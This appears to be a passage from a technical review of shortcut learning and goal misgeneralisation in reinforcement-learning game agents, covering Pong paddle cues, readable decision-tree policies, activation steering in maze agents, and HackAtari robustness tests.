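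To measure how closely it does so, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, was 99.6%. The rank correlations were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall). A straight line that predicts the ball's height from the opponent's would leave about 0.8% of the variance unexplained ($1 - 0.996^2 \approx 0.008$). A random agent rarely returns the ball, so the correlation may differ slightly in a skilled agent's longer rallies.

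Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the tree relies on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers, which makes the paddle a more reliable guide. This is plausible for agents that learn from pixels, but it less clearly applies to SCoBots. Their object positions came from OCAtari, a program that supplies ground-truth information about objects in Atari games. Flickering could affect SCoBots only if OCAtari also failed to report the ball when the game didn't draw it. Training both kinds of agent on a version of Pong with a steady ball would test the explanation.

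### A hidden opponent and a lazy one

The researchers then made two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the other, it is visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

When the opponent was hidden, the concept-based agents and the pixel agents fell to the level of random play. Performance dropped similarly for pixel agents trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm, so the problem wasn't specific to Proximal Policy Optimization.

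TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* reports that the pixel agents' performance also dropped against the lazy opponent, and that they chose counterintuitive actions. This could happen because the lazy opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, just when the agent most needs to know where the ball is going. In the invented example, suppose the opponent returned the ball at height 50 and stayed there while the ball rose to 120. The opponent's paddle is now 30 pixels below the agent's, so a rule that follows the opponent moves the agent's paddle down, away from the ball.

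Each version makes up for a weakness in the other. Hiding the opponent produces screens the agent never saw in training, so a network might respond badly to the missing object even if it normally relied on the ball. The lazy version keeps every object on the screen and mainly changes how the opponent's position relates to the ball's. This also creates unfamiliar arrangements, but an agent that relied on the ball should have little trouble with them.

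The lazy version doesn't seem harder for people. In a user study for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, non-expert players averaged −15.19 on ordinary Pong and −12.2 against the lazy opponent. The 95% confidence intervals, −18 to −10 and −17 to −6, overlap too much to establish that the lazy version was easier. Random play scored −20.62 in both versions, so the change didn't automatically raise every player's score.

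This was hard to see in the pixel agents' importance maps. For both training algorithms, the maps marked all three moving objects, the ball and the two paddles. A good player might well watch all three, for instance to aim the ball past the opponent, so the maps looked reassuring. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the results call into question how faithful and how detailed such maps are.

The criticism that the maps lack detail is stronger than the criticism that they are unfaithful. The maps marked the opponent's paddle, which the agents depended on, but couldn't show what the agents used it for. They also marked the ball, but this may not have been unfaithful, because the agents may have used the ball's position to some extent even though they couldn't play without the opponent's position.

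### Removing the opponent from the concepts

Because the concepts in a SCoBot have names, a person can delete, or prune, the ones the agent shouldn't use and then retrain it. Users can prune whole objects, some of their properties, or the relations between them, either entirely or only for a particular pair of objects. In Pong, for example, they could prune colours and the displayed scores, which don't matter for play. They can also prune actions, since the Atari controller's "left", "right" and "fire" do nothing useful in Pong.

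To correct the Pong agents, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, so the agents' actions could no longer depend on the opponent. Removing only the vertical distance between the paddles might not have been enough, because an agent could have recovered the same information from the opponent's vertical position or from another relation.

SCoBots trained with such corrections, which the researchers call guided agents, averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before the corrections. They could also play the version with the hidden opponent. They won points by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach. This strategy doesn't require information about the opponent's position.

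The guided agents' success shows that an agent can win without seeing the opponent, so the other agents' collapse can't be explained by a lack of necessary information in the hidden-opponent version. It doesn't show that the guided agents would cope with other changes, because ordinary Pong and the hidden-opponent version are the same game for an agent whose inputs never include the opponent.

Pruning also rules out legitimate uses of a concept. A more skilful agent might use the opponent's position to decide where to aim, and the guided agent cannot learn to do this.

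Delfosse and colleagues describe another correction that leaves the opponent in place. They gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. Their original purpose was to deal with the scarcity of reward in Pong. To win a point, an agent usually has to hit the ball with one of the outer three pixels at either end of its paddle, while the ball's height varies over 156 pixels. Allowing for the shots that the opponent still returns, they estimated the chance of a winning shot as

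$$\frac{6}{156} \times 0.78 \approx 3\%.$$

An untrained agent won a point about once every 2,230 steps, or about once every 820 steps with the extra reward. The researchers observed that agents trained with the extra reward also learned to play without relying on the opponent. The usual reward is nearly the same whether an agent follows the ball or the opponent, whereas the extra reward depends directly on the distance to the ball.

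Extra rewards can introduce new errors. In the game Skiing, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags, the researchers first rewarded their agent for being close to the flags, and it learned to stop between them. They corrected this by adding a reward for speed.

### Is this goal misalignment?

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure goal misalignment. The side-goal would presumably be to keep level with the opponent's paddle, but neither altered version of the game can confirm this.

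If the opponent is hidden, an agent with this side-goal would fail, and so would an agent that used the opponent only to locate the ball. In the lazy version, the opponent's paddle is visible, so an agent can keep level with it. But doing so wouldn't show which kind of agent it is, because an agent that treats the opponent's height as the ball's height would also move to that height.

Shah and colleagues require that the agent keep its relevant capabilities, which gives a clearer answer. A CoinRun agent can still avoid monsters and cross gaps wherever the coin is. In Pong, almost the whole skill is moving the paddle to where the ball will arrive. If an agent locates the ball by looking at the opponent, it loses that skill when it loses the cue.

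A fall to random play therefore looks more like a capability failure caused by a spurious cue than competent pursuit of another goal. The agent might count as a borderline case if it could learn to use the ball with very little retraining.

### Does the tree explain the other networks?

When a SCoBot acts through its decision tree, the tree is its policy, so anyone who reads it correctly knows exactly how the agent decides. However, the path for one game state shows only the conditions checked in that state, and other branches might use the ball more. The conclusion that the agent largely ignores the ball therefore also needed the tests with altered opponents.

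The tree is weaker evidence about the small network that VIPER distilled it from. VIPER fits the tree to the network's actions in games of ordinary Pong, where the opponent's height and the ball's height are almost interchangeable. If the network followed the ball, a tree that followed the opponent could still copy its actions very accurately. For example, if the ball is 40 pixels above the agent's paddle and the opponent is 42 pixels above, both rules move the paddle up. Distillation could therefore introduce a spurious cue that the network never used. A high score on ordinary Pong would not reveal this, but comparing how the tree and the network play against a lazy opponent could.

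The pixel network is a separate agent, with different inputs and a different training run. VIPER never copied it, so the tree can't prove anything about how it works. The tree did suggest that a good Pong agent might depend on the opponent's paddle, a hypothesis nobody had thought to test. The evidence that the pixel agents do depend on it is that they failed when the opponent disappeared or stopped moving.

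Even that failure doesn't show that the pixel network compares the two paddles' heights as the tree does. The network might instead combine the opponent's position with the ball's, giving the opponent more weight. The least-squares rule in the earlier illustration did this, with weights of 0.83 for the opponent and 0.17 for the ball. Such a mixture would be consistent with both the importance maps and the failures.

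### Training a tree directly

One way to avoid the uncertainty of distillation is to train the tree itself by reinforcement learning. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, introduced a method called SYMPOL that does this. They write the policy as

$$\pi(s) = \sum_l a_l\, L_l(s),$$

where $a_l$ is the action at leaf $l$, one of the tree's end points. $L_l(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ leads to that leaf and 0 otherwise, so only one term counts.

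The difficulty is that reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, while a decision tree changes abruptly. Moving a threshold slightly usually has no effect on the action, and then suddenly reverses it. SYMPOL calculates each test as

$$\text{round}\big(\sigma(s_i - \tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $s_i$ is the number being tested and $\tau$ is the threshold. If $s_i = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.1$, then $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$, which rounds to 1, or "yes". When the agent acts, it uses the rounded value. When the training algorithm works out how to adjust the threshold, it leaves out the rounding and uses the slope of $\sigma$, which here is about 0.25. SYMPOL chooses which number to test in a similar way.

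The critic is still an ordinary neural network, but this doesn't make the policy harder to read, since only the actor chooses actions.

Other researchers have trained "soft" decision trees, which change smoothly but are harder to read. In CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, one SYMPOL tree first tests whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.8. A comparable soft tree first computes a weighted sum of four measurements and converts it into a probability of taking each branch, so the final action is a weighted mixture of all the leaves. Converting a soft tree into an ordinary one makes it readable but can change its behaviour considerably.

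Marton and colleagues compared their trees with neural networks and with trees that VIPER distilled from such networks. The table gives the average reward from 25 test episodes, and higher is better. The VIPER trees had up to eight levels of tests.

| Task | Neural network | VIPER tree | SYMPOL tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −72 | −75 | −80 |
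| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 241 | −169 | −57 |
| LavaGap, larger version (crossing a strip of lava) | 0.760 | 0.801 | 0.953 |
| DistShift (reaching a goal past lava) | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.939 |

In Lunar Lander, the distilled tree did far worse than the neural network, so its rules can't explain how the network lands. Training a tree directly from reward, as SYMPOL does, avoids this mismatch because the tree that people read is the policy itself. But the policy may be worse, and the SYMPOL tree also scored much lower than the neural network.

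The differences were small in other tasks, and in DistShift the distilled tree scored as well as the neural network. But for the same reason as in Pong, equal scores don't guarantee that the two follow the same rule.

### A failure predicted from the tree

DistShift is a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The agent could see only a 3 by 3 block of squares around it, a size Marton and colleagues chose to make the tree easy to display. Each test in the tree checks whether a particular object, such as lava or a wall, is on a particular square of that block.

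The SYMPOL tree solved the training level consistently. When the researchers read it, they found that it kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava and nothing that amounted to looking for the goal, which the agent reached because following the wall happened to lead there.

From this, the researchers could clearly predict that the agent would fail if the goal or the lava moved. When they placed both at random, the agent followed the wall and got stuck at the lava. Neural-network policies, which nobody could read in this way, behaved the same.

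The researchers then retrained the agent on levels with random positions. The new tree contained rules for avoiding lava and walls, recognising the goal and moving into it, and the agent solved randomised levels. The researchers could read both trees to check that the agent's rule had changed as well as its score.

Marton and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralisation, but as with Pong, capability failure seems the better description. The agent could be said to have pursued the unintended goal of following the wall, but an agent that gets stuck has also lost the ability to move around the level. To reach the moved goal, it would have to learn to get past lava, which the tree had no rule for. The spurious cue here is the wall, which guided the agent to the goal only because the level's layout was fixed.

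Reading the tree before running the test gives this case an advantage over explanations that researchers propose after seeing a failure. But the predicted failure was likely whatever the tree contained, because DistShift was designed to test how agents cope with changed levels. The Pong tree is better evidence that reading a policy can uncover unknown errors, because it revealed a problem that its researchers hadn't expected.

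*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the DistShift case and argues that if distillation has lost information, people can't be sure they are interpreting the real policy. This argument applies when a neural network makes the decisions and the tree only explains them. If designers use the distilled tree itself to control the agent, as they can with SCoBots, the explanation is exact, but the tree may not perform well enough.

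### What readable policies depend on

Someone has to supply the concepts in advance. Delfosse and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest relations for Pong, and its suggestions included the angle at which the ball approaches and the time until it reaches the paddle. But their prompt had already explained the aim of the game and named its objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent needs a description of the maze as well as a list of objects and distances.

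The choice of concepts also limits which errors researchers can find. A SCoBot can depend only on concepts in its list, while a pixel network can use anything on the screen. If the opponent had been missing from the list from the start, the concept-based agent would have learned to follow the ball, and its tree would have looked sensible. The pixel agents would still have depended on the opponent, but nobody would have had reason to suspect it. Similarly, researchers could find a dependence on the end wall in a concept-based CoinRun agent only if someone had included the wall as an object.

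Object extraction was also unrealistically accurate. Delfosse and colleagues used ground-truth data from OCAtari, while a robot would have to detect objects with a camera and would sometimes miss them or misjudge their positions. Small errors could change an action whenever a value is close to a threshold. Detection errors could also encourage an agent to rely on spurious cues. If a detector often missed the ball but reliably found the larger paddles, an agent trained with it would have more incentive to follow the opponent.

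Distillation can also fail outright, as it did for one of the three distilled agents for the submarine game Seaquest. That failure lowered the SCoBots' average below that of the pixel agents. Across the five control tasks that Marton and colleagues studied, trees made by a simpler distillation method scored on average 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations below the networks they imitated, depending on the tree's depth. The corresponding difference for SYMPOL was close to zero.

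Larger trees can copy a network more closely, but they are harder to read. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant ones were removed, whereas distilled trees with up to eight levels averaged about 292. The trees in the original VIPER study had around 1,000, because the study's main purpose was to let computers verify a policy's properties. Even a tree of moderate size can contain unnecessary tests. In one 59-node SYMPOL tree for CartPole, many of the lower nodes tested the cart's position, although an agent can solve the task perfectly without it.

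A person can spot an error in a readable rule only if they know what the rule should be. Delfosse and colleagues assume that the person correcting an agent knows the task well enough. The comparison between the paddles looked suspicious because anyone who has played Pong knows to watch the ball. In an industrial control task with dozens of correlated sensor readings, even an expert might not know which ones a good policy should use.

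## Finding goal representations inside a network

Most agents are neural networks that nobody designed to be readable, but researchers can still search them for a concept. They find activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) that vary with the concept, then change them to see whether the agent behaves differently. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, whose network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and 15 convolutional layers. During the agent's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

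### An agent that often does seek the cheese

The maze agent trained with the cheese exactly in the corner ignored cheese placed elsewhere. The agent trained with the cheese in the 5 by 5 region went to the cheese in some mazes, headed for the top right corner in others, and sometimes reached neither.

To find out what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 random mazes. They kept only mazes that had a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, and had the cheese outside the training region. In the roughly 5,000 mazes that remained, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, which is also the accuracy of always guessing "cheese".

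They then predicted the agent's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Together, the three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy in mazes not used for fitting.

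The cheese's distance from the corner was the most useful of the three: leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues concluded that visual closeness also attracts the agent, although an efficient maze-solver's choices should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not how close it looks across a wall. The small drop in accuracy makes this conclusion less secure, as do the results when they repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes. Straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

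Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context. The statistics show that its choices aren't random, but a single rule that weighed the closeness of the cheese against a constant preference for the corner could produce similar statistics. They therefore also examined the network's activations.

### Tracking a concept is not the same as using it

The researchers chose a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly preserves the layout of the maze, for 32,768 activations in all. They moved the cheese, looked at the channels, and found 11 that tracked it. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive activations appeared wherever the cheese was.

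A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does. Suppose a Pong controller stores the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, but computes its action from the paddle's height alone. Anyone could read the ball's height from the stored numbers, but changing that number would not change the action.

Researchers often read concepts from activations with a linear probe, a model that predicts a concept from a weighted sum $w \cdot g + b$ of the activations $g$. They choose $w$ and $b$ to fit examples for which they know the right answer. If the probe then predicts the concept well on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept in a simple form, but later layers may not use it.

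Spurious concepts make probes even harder to interpret. Suppose the controller stored only the opponent's height. In ordinary Pong, a probe for the ball's height could still be very accurate, because the two heights are almost the same. This would suggest that the network stores the ball's height, even though it stores nothing about the ball. Testing the probe on games against a lazy opponent would reveal the mistake.

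### Swapping activations between mazes

Activation resampling tests whether later layers use the information. Mini and colleagues applied it to the 11 channels as follows:

1. They ran the network on maze A and recorded its most probable action.
2. They ran it on a different maze, B, and recorded the activations of the 11 channels.
3. They ran it on maze A again, replaced those channels' activations with the ones from maze B, and let the later layers compute the action.

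If the channels affect the agent only by indicating where the cheese is, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese's location differed and 11% when it was the same. The channels therefore influence the agent's choice, largely by indicating where the cheese is. The 11% suggests that they also carry other information that affects the choice.

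Another measure gave a weaker result. Over all the open squares in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% with the cheese in a random location and 0.88% with it in the same location, so most of the change had nothing to do with where the cheese was. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, which gives no sign that those channels tracked the cheese. The averages may be small because many squares have only one sensible way forward, wherever the cheese is.

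### Redirecting the agent with one number

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

They measured this control with a normalised path probability,

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

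where $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the $t$ actions that lead directly to the target square. This is a kind of average probability per step, which makes long and short routes comparable. The researchers removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These figures are not the probability of reaching the target. If every step of a 10-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole route only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695 per step. The agent might also reach the target after a detour, which this measure doesn't count.

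Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. Control also weakened as targets got further from the path between the agent's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top right corner. The researchers' forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the edit as reliable for targets in the upper right and less reliable elsewhere. The edits could move the apparent location of the cheese, but they didn't remove the agent's tendency to go to the top right. When the researchers swapped in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

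### Subtracting a goal

The researchers next tried steering vectors, which are fixed patterns that they added to or subtracted from the layer's activations. To make a "cheese vector", they placed the agent at the start of a maze and recorded the layer's activations $A$ with and without cheese:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A_{\text{with cheese}} - A_{\text{without cheese}}.$$

In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector as the agent moved made it much less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect.

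Subtracting the vector at the starting square must have the same effect as removing the cheese, because it gives the later layers exactly the activations $A_{\text{without cheese}}$. The test is therefore informative only after the agent has moved. The agent usually still behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to remove the cheese from one place in the network's representation of the maze, rather than remove a general tendency to seek cheese.

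The "top-right vector" comes closer to the spurious target. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that a path led to its extreme top right, recorded the network's activations, and subtracted its activations for the original maze. Adding the resulting vector made the agent more likely to go to the top right corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there.

If the vector represented the goal of reaching the corner, subtracting it should have weakened that goal. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. But the vector might mainly represent an open path near the corner, since that was the difference between the two mazes. In either case, the researchers could suppress pursuit of the intended goal but not of the spurious one, and correcting the agent would require the opposite.

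### Interventions with and without controls

An intervention that changes behaviour is convincing evidence only if an arbitrary disturbance of the same size has less effect. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, checked this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did much better with the agent's activations as input than with the raw board, so they weren't just computing the answers from the board.

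The researchers then used the probes to change the agent's plans. Adding the probe's weights for "the agent will never step here" to the activations for a square should make the agent avoid that square. In 200 levels designed to test whether this could make the agent take a longer route, interventions on the third layer succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. When the researchers tried to make the agent push a box by a longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the plans, though they are plans for solving the puzzle, which is the goal the designers intended.

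In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned to predict the next frames of Breakout and Pong. A world model is a learned simulator in which an agent can train. Unlike a policy, it doesn't choose actions.

Zhang measures how well probes recover objects' positions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, the best linear probes reached 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. Probes on the raw pixels failed, so the world models had made the ball's position easier to read. For the player's paddle, probes on both models scored above 0.99, but so did probes on the raw pixels, so this is little evidence of what the models had learned. In Pong, probes recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98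 for DIAMOND.

Zhang also shifted the activations of IRIS along the probes' directions in Breakout. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, which Zhang interprets as evidence that the model uses the information the probes detect. But larger shifts in almost any direction are likely to change predictions more, and Zhang doesn't describe a comparison with random directions. The test also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball appeared in the expected place.

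Even a perfect version of this study couldn't show whether a Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle. A good simulator has to represent both the ball and the opponent to draw the next frame, but a policy trained inside it could use either one to decide where to move.

An intervention can also fail to change a network's behaviour even though the network uses the information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to move through a grid to a goal square. Probes could recover the goal's approximate location from the activations of a single layer. The researchers then replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in any one of three layers never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all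 layers at once always did. The information seems to be spread across layers, so a negative result from one layer doesn't show that the agent ignores the information.

Removing activations can show that they matter without revealing what they represent. The Pong agents in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had only 1 to 64 active neurons in one layer, and removing these lowered the agents' score to −21, the worst possible. The agents clearly needed these neurons, but the neurons could have tracked the ball, the opponent's paddle or a mixture of the two.

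Interventions can also mislead by creating activations that a network would never produce itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this is common for many methods. It is sometimes harmless, but it can also trigger normally dormant pathways, as setting one activation to 5.5 might. Resampling is safer because its activations come from real mazes, although a mixture of 11 channels from one maze and 117 from another might never occur naturally.

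### The search for spurious goals

Very little work has located the representation of a spurious goal, rather than the intended one, inside a game-playing agent. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have found such a representation and shown that removing it stops the unwanted behaviour. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* describes methods for automatically detecting and correcting spurious correlations as underexplored.

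The closest recent work is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. It studied an agent trained on Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order to unlock the way to a gem. The researchers then put the keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze with no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

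Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed which object the agent pursued. This method replaced one unnecessary target with another more easily than it restored the intended one, the gem. In one late layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time. The best result for the gem was 3% in that layer and 50% in the first layer.

The researchers traced this behaviour to strongly negative activations that marked places the agent still had to visit. When they set these activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. This result is better evidence than most of their other edits to individual channels provide, because those edits needed extreme values, while zero is within the normal range for these activations. But when they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever was in them.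 The activations therefore marked where to go, and the experiment did not isolate a preference for the blue key.

They also used sparse autoencoders to look for a separate feature for each object. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero at any time. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the aim is to separate activations that respond to several things into features that each respond to one. Training typically minimises a quantity such as

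$$\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j |z_j|,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version of $h$. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises activity in $z$, to an extent set by $\beta$.

In the Heist agent, the autoencoders found no feature specific to any key or to the gem. A single feature could direct the agent to different objects depending on the feature's value. Yet a linear probe on one layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy. The network encoded the target, but not as one feature per object, so a search for a "blue key feature" would have missed it.

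Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, had more success with an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets according to a hidden rule. They selected features for which the relevant concept was present at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. The selected features covered 78.5% of decisions involving a given shape and all decisions involving a given bucket. But when any of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. They also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's actions, which include the choice of bucket, so it isn't surprising that it found features for buckets.

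These were also concepts the agent was supposed to learn, and Tan and colleagues didn't change the features to see whether its behaviour changed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a suitable test, in which researchers switch off a feature and compare the effect on the output it supposedly controls with the average effect on all other outputs. If the two effects are about equal, the feature may have no specific role.

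Other studies have observed a spurious target without finding its internal representation. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks in a few hand-picked mazes. In a maze without cheese, the network moved up with a probability of over 80%. To check whether it was just biased towards moving up, they built a maze in which the route to the corner began with a step to the left, and the network moved left with a probability of 96%. They also considered whether the agent went to the corner only as a step towards the cheese, but when they placed it in the corner, it had less than a 10% chance of moving left, towards the cheese. These tests support the corner as a target, but Trim and Grayston didn't alter the network's activations to find what produces this behaviour.

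Arghal and colleagues' language model also sometimes collected a useless object. When they added a key to a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys are important in games. But they probed the model only for the agent, the goal, walls and open squares, not for the key.

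Some agents may have no separate representation of the spurious target. The maze agent clearly represents the cheese, even when it goes elsewhere, but Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent seems not to represent the coin at all. An agent that only moves right needs to detect obstacles, but it doesn't need to represent the end of the level as a destination. Its spurious target could be a default built into the network's weights, with no activation that depends on whether the target is present.

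## Testing agents on altered versions of their games

Researchers can also test for a spurious concept by altering the environment and observing what the agent does, without having to find the concept inside the network. Moving the coin in CoinRun and stopping the opponent in Pong each tested for one suspected concept in this way. HackAtari, the set of modified Atari games, allows such tests in dozens of games. Other researchers have automated part of the search for situations where an agent fails.

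### Why an easier game is a better test

Blüml and colleagues mainly test agents on simplifications, which people play at least as well as the original games. In Freeway, for example, the player moves a chicken up and down across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. If the cars stop, crossing becomes trivial for anyone who understands the game. If an agent's score collapses in this version, extra difficulty can't be the cause, so the agent probably never relied on what makes the game playable. It may have depended on some regularity in the moving traffic instead.

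This reasoning assumes that the altered game is easier for the agent as well as for people, and that the change hasn't disrupted the agent in some other way, but each of these assumptions is sometimes false.

### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so HackAtari alters numbers in the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars travel in line.

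Finding the right cell can take some work. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 affects the opponent. Some other modifications, such as a new maze, apply only at the start of an episode, and others change the reward instead of the game. *HackAtari* introduced 50 variations of 16 games in 2024, and by 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

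Some changes are tiny. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind a row of shields, and HackAtari can move the shields one or three pixels to the right. Agents usually receive the screen shrunk from 160 pixels wide to 84, so a one-pixel shift moves the shields only about half a pixel in the agent's input.

### What happened when the games got easier

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on 17 games. Four used DQN or one of its variants (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), which estimate how much reward each action will bring. The other two used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and IMPALA, which both train an actor and a critic. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and each played 30 episodes of each version without further training.

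For comparison, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Players received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores.

The May 2025 version of the paper is inconsistent about the numbers of participants and variations. It reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but elsewhere it mentions 134. It gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, and its full list contains 32.

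The table shows scores on the original game followed by scores on the altered one.

| Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Boxing: player's character coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
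| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Seaquest: enemies removed | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Raw scores can be misleading, because a change may also make points easier or harder to get by chance. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of random play, $R$, from each score, $M$, and calculate the relative change:

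$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

In Freeway, random play scores 0 with moving cars and about 0.5 with stopped ones. The PPO agents' change is therefore $(7.0 - 31)/31$, or −77%, while people improved by 99%.

People improved greatly on 11 of the 15 games and more modestly on two. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where police cars that chase the player replaced two banks, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. Neither change clearly simplifies the game.

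IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. One of the ten appears to be Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62. Random play's score rose further, from 63 to 90, so the formula gives a loss of 57%. IMPALA's scores in games such as Boxing and Frostbite collapsed with or without this adjustment for random play.

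It isn't clear why IMPALA did better than the others. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its network design and aspects of its training algorithm may have helped. But the paper describes the PPO agents' network as a simpler design in one place and as IMPALA's own in another, so readers can't tell from the comparison how much the network contributed.

### Agents that receive objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that get information about objects instead of raw pixels. Some get simplified images with masks marking the objects, and others, like SCoBots, get lists of objects and their properties. These agents mostly coped with colour changes. One type of mask-based agent scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its character was red, and in Breakout it scored 259 with the original colours and 256 with a red paddle and ball.

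Most changes to gameplay still caused large drops in score. When the ice in Frostbite stopped moving or the enemies in Seaquest disappeared, most object-based agents scored close to zero. SCoBots with decision trees were the most robust, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

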